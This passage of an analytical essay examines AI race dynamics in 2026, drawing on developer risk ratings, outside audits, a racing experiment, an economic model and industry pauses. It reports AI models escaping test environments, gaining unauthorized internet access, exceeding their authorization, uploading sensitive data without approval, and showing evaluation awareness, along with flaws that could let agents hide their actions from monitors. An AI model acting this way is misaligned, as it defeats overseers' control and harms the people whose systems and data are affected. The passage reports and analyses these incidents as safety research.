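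OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol did. Astra could have misbehaved less, or reviewers could have missed more of its misbehavior. The more they relied on the chain of thought to find problems, the weaker the evidence that Astra is better aligned.

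However, some misbehavior, such as an unauthorized payment or a deleted file, is visible without reading a model's notes. OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take such actions in realistic tests of web browsing and office work. That makes it less likely that a failure of detection explains the whole improvement.

Competition could make monitoring even harder. Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without one, a company that kept its models easy to monitor would risk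 falling behind rivals that did not, if the less readable designs performed better.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic sums up its evidence on each major model in a few words. In February 2026, it rated the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview kept the rating at "very low" while acknowledging that the risk was higher than for earlier models. On 24 July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, as very low.

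By 1 September the risk rating had changed to "low rather than very low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. The company had evidently been somewhat too confident, and it changed its mind because of these incidents rather than a bad score on an alignment test.

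These ratings describe particular models and their safeguards. The hazard in the two-player game is the chance that a race to build far more powerful AI ends in catastrophe, which could be high even if every current model were safe. A modern version of Pike's clever briefer might still present the ratings as evidence about that hazard.

Anthropic bases its ratings on more than tests. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, sets out a chain of claims, including that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports that claim with experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the models, and the alignment assessment. Other claims concern safeguards that should limit the harm if a model misbehaves. The report lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company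 believes.

Outside reviewers have checked some of this. In March, METR (2026) agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6 but doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because evaluation awareness might have weakened its results and it had missed some minor misaligned behavior that METR knew of. METR added that its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Such evidence is available only after a model is released, so it would not help a government decide whether to start an intelligence recursion.

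METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating research in any key field. Readers who have only a weak published case for a rating can't tell whether the rating is right, though it may be.

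Outside review is uneven. METR also ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report and had not done so. Developers also have some say over what outsiders publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol.

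### Bad results that developers publish

Companies disclosed many of these findings when they could have kept them private, which suggests they were not simply trying to look safe. OpenAI announced Astra's lower monitorability on the day it released the model, and Anthropic downgraded its own risk rating. OpenAI had also disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved more often than its predecessor. Transformer reports that in about 1 in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service.

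This kind of candor makes officials less likely to wrongly believe that *h* is 8 percent because a company misled them. It helps less when the company is mistaken too, and a model that detects when it is being tested can mislead an honest developer as easily as a dishonest one.

Some measures have also improved. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model, released on 22 September, has the best scores to date on Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. It is also much less likely than other recent models to exceed its instructions or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic broadened the audit to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modeled on real incidents, which should make a good score more informative.

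Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model nevertheless keeps the alignment risk at "low" rather than returning it to "very low". It also reports that, in tests without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious computer-security requests less often than any other model compared. METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 before its release, but assessed only its effect on AI research, not its alignment.

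## What experiments and the AI industry's conduct show

If partial safety encourages racing, people should take more risks when they believe the danger is smaller. An online experiment tested something close to this with real people and small sums of money. The leading AI companies also publicly paused and restarted work in 2026, which gives some idea of what influences them.

### An experiment with a £2 prize

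In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race took nine rounds on average.

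Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Choosing Unsafe also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player earned 0.6.

A player who won or tied, but not one who lost, risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

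Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The table shows what a player would earn on average by making the same choice in every round, and how often participants chose Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
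| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

In the 10 percent group, always choosing Unsafe beats always choosing Safe whatever the rival does. In the other two groups, a player who expects the rival to stay Safe earns more by staying Safe too. A fall in the hazard causes the same change from a trust dilemma to a race in the two-player game. But the players' behavior changed much less than their incentives did. Unsafe choices rose by only about 8 percentage points.

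Even that increase is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare only the 60 and 90 percent groups, which behaved almost identically. They added the 10 percent group later, and its members differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

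The rules may explain why a maximum risk of 90 percent deterred so few people. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win. In a nine-round race, that choice carried a 7 percent chance of a setback in the 60 percent group and a 10 percent chance in the 90 percent group. It would have raised average earnings from 59 units to about 100 in both groups. Players at every level of risk therefore had a reason to choose Unsafe at least once, which gave their rivals a reason to do the same.

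Lower risk did not make players reckless enough to cancel the benefit. At the average rates of Unsafe play, a winner's chance of a setback was about 51 percent in the 90 percent group, 33 percent in the 60 percent group and 6 percent in the 10 percent group. This matches the two-player game's prediction for when both sides are already racing. The experiment could not test whether lower risk draws in people who would otherwise wait, because even the Safe choice moved a company forward.

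### Copying a rival and falling behind

The rival's last move predicted behavior better than the level of risk did. In one version of the analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70 percent chance after an Unsafe one. Players' appetite for risk, measured before the race by their choice among six gambles, did not predict how they raced.

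The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

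Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the data failed to support their original hypotheses. The type of analysis they had registered in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. With that analysis, the effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. They caution that none of these associations shows that one move caused the next.

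They also simulated which simple strategies would spread if players tended to imitate successful ones. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it was to start with Safe and then copy. Greater danger can therefore matter by changing the opening move, since two players who both start with Safe and copy each other will keep choosing Safe.

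In the experiment, a reckless winner harmed only themselves, which is the largest difference from AI. If the risk were shared, people might be more careful because losing would no longer protect them, but they might also be less careful because their own restraint would remove only part of the risk.

The experiment also could not show that competition matters more than danger, because every player had a rival and the same prize, so there was no group without competition for comparison. The players also knew the exact risk, which governments and AI companies do not, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of overstated confidence.

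### How much of the hurry comes from competition

Gan used a model rather than volunteers to separate the reasons for racing. In the model, three companies develop AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, each puts half of its computing power into capability research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If they instead followed a common rule that maximized their combined profits, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6 percent, even without extra safety research.

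A company in the model slows down only if another month of delay removes enough danger. Gan measures this as a reduction in the cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. Under the common rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing company requires 8.3 points, for three reasons:

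- Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, because later profits are worth less.
- Each company counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for all three, which adds 0.5 points.
- The contest for customers adds about 7.5 points, because a head start improves a company's chance of leading the market.

Removing either of the last two reasons would greatly slow the companies. Without the contest, each would put only 0.33 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent. If the contest remained but each company counted all the danger from its own research, each would put in 3.1 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 33 percent. The two reasons reinforce each other, because a company that counts only a third of the danger gives everything it gains from speed three times as much weight relative to that danger.

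The contest therefore explains 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes that reason first, and 39 percent if he removes it second, for an average of 65 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the average falls to 44 percent.

Gan assumed how fast companies race and calculated how strong the contest would have to be to produce that speed, so these shares are not measurements of real companies. The 75 percent figure is a judgment from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the true figure were below about 12 percent, impatience and disregard for rivals' losses could explain the assumed speed without any contest. A company confident in its safety work may therefore move fast even if no rival is close behind.

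The model also allows a direct test of risk compensation. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept racing at the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. As in the experiment, better safety leads the racers to take more risk but still leaves them safer, because they were already racing.

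### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as Gan describes it, each company should have four layers of safeguards. Internal controls monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team makes sure the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator provides an independent check, and a board committee oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

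The accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits. It suggests that the steps might later become law, but Gan points out that such a law would still let each company choose its own speed.

A voluntary promise to go slowly would also achieve little in his model. If one company cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

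Audits could still change what companies believe about the danger, an effect that Gan's model leaves out. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable.

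In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors. He thought the agreements plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under the accord, but not Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. If outsiders see only what a company selects for them, rivals have less reason to trust a favorable report.

### Pauses and restarts in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in the second half of the year:

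- **18 August.** OpenAI had paused some frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.
- **31 August.** Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its own models had been involved in incidents during such evaluations.
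- **20 September.** OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.
- **28 September.** Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do.
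- **1 October.** OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, though it did not announce this until 23 October.
- **November.** Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.
- **30 November.** OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people.

Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company says it repaired. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents could not easily reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. The company also blocked internet access and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

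Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had also uncovered several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

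Anthropic's November delay was different because no incident prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay will last at least six weeks. Anthropic could extend it beyond January if progress on safety falls short, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*.

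### Why the companies stopped and started

OpenAI's conduct in September fits the claim that a developer's confidence in its safety measures determines how fast it moves. The company stopped when a model got past its controls and restarted once it believed the controls were stronger. Altman has since proposed a similar general rule. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes him as saying that limits on superintelligence "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases".

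If partial safety encourages racing, good news about safety should lead developers to take risks they had previously refused. In September, however, bad news interrupted work already under way, and repairs allowed it to continue. None of these events shows a company going faster than it had intended because of a safety advance.

The repairs also addressed containment rather than alignment. OpenAI described better barriers and monitoring, but no evidence that its models had become less inclined to break out. A developer can therefore become confident enough to continue without learning much about what its models are trying to do.

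Competition helps explain why the pauses were short. OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic accepted the delay in a close race, even though its Responsible Scaling Policy makes a firm promise to delay only if the company is well ahead or all its close competitors are careful.

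Competition can also reward caution. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a specific responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. But if he is right about recruitment, a company might slow down partly to attract staff, and its rivals might copy it for the same reason. Players in the experiment also seemed to copy their rivals, though the evidence mostly concerned unsafe choices.

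The companies also had more immediate reasons to stop. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. A company whose agents intrude on other people's systems risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. Those harms fall largely on the company itself, like the setbacks in the experiment. A company might stop to avoid them and still accept a risk of catastrophe that it shares with everyone else.

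How much a company gives up also matters. OpenAI's restart covered training and internal use, which suggests it kept selling its existing products during the pause. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up a planned release, so it is stronger evidence than the pause that safety concerns can outweigh revenue. But a model that goes beyond its instructions might also have been hard to sell.

Outsiders mostly hear about pauses that companies choose to announce. If a company saw a warning sign and carried on, the public might never find out, so the list above probably makes the industry look more responsive to danger than it is.

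### A rule based on confidence

OpenAI's November proposal would require AI developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold of capability. The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and by other tests. Pachocki had called for shared measures of this kind in an essay eight days earlier.

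Under a shared rule, a cautious company would no longer fall behind a careless one. But every company would depend on the same tests, so if the results were misleading, all of them could cross a threshold together.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, say there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. Under a rule based on that view, a breakthrough in alignment would not by itself allow a company to speed up.

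### What company behavior cannot show about governments

None of these events involved a government pausing or restarting its own AI project. A government could do either in secret, and it has no customers to lose. It might also value winning for national security reasons that the experiment's £2 prize and Gan's commercial contest do not reflect.

The pauses were too short to test how the United States would behave if caution threatened its lead over China. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. Even if every other American company slowed down too and Chinese developers did not, one company's six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of that gap, and OpenAI's 11-day pause would use up at most about 6 percent.

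Even a longer American pause might not show how much Chinese officials feared losing control of AI. Chinese developers could slow down simply because they had no new American models to follow.
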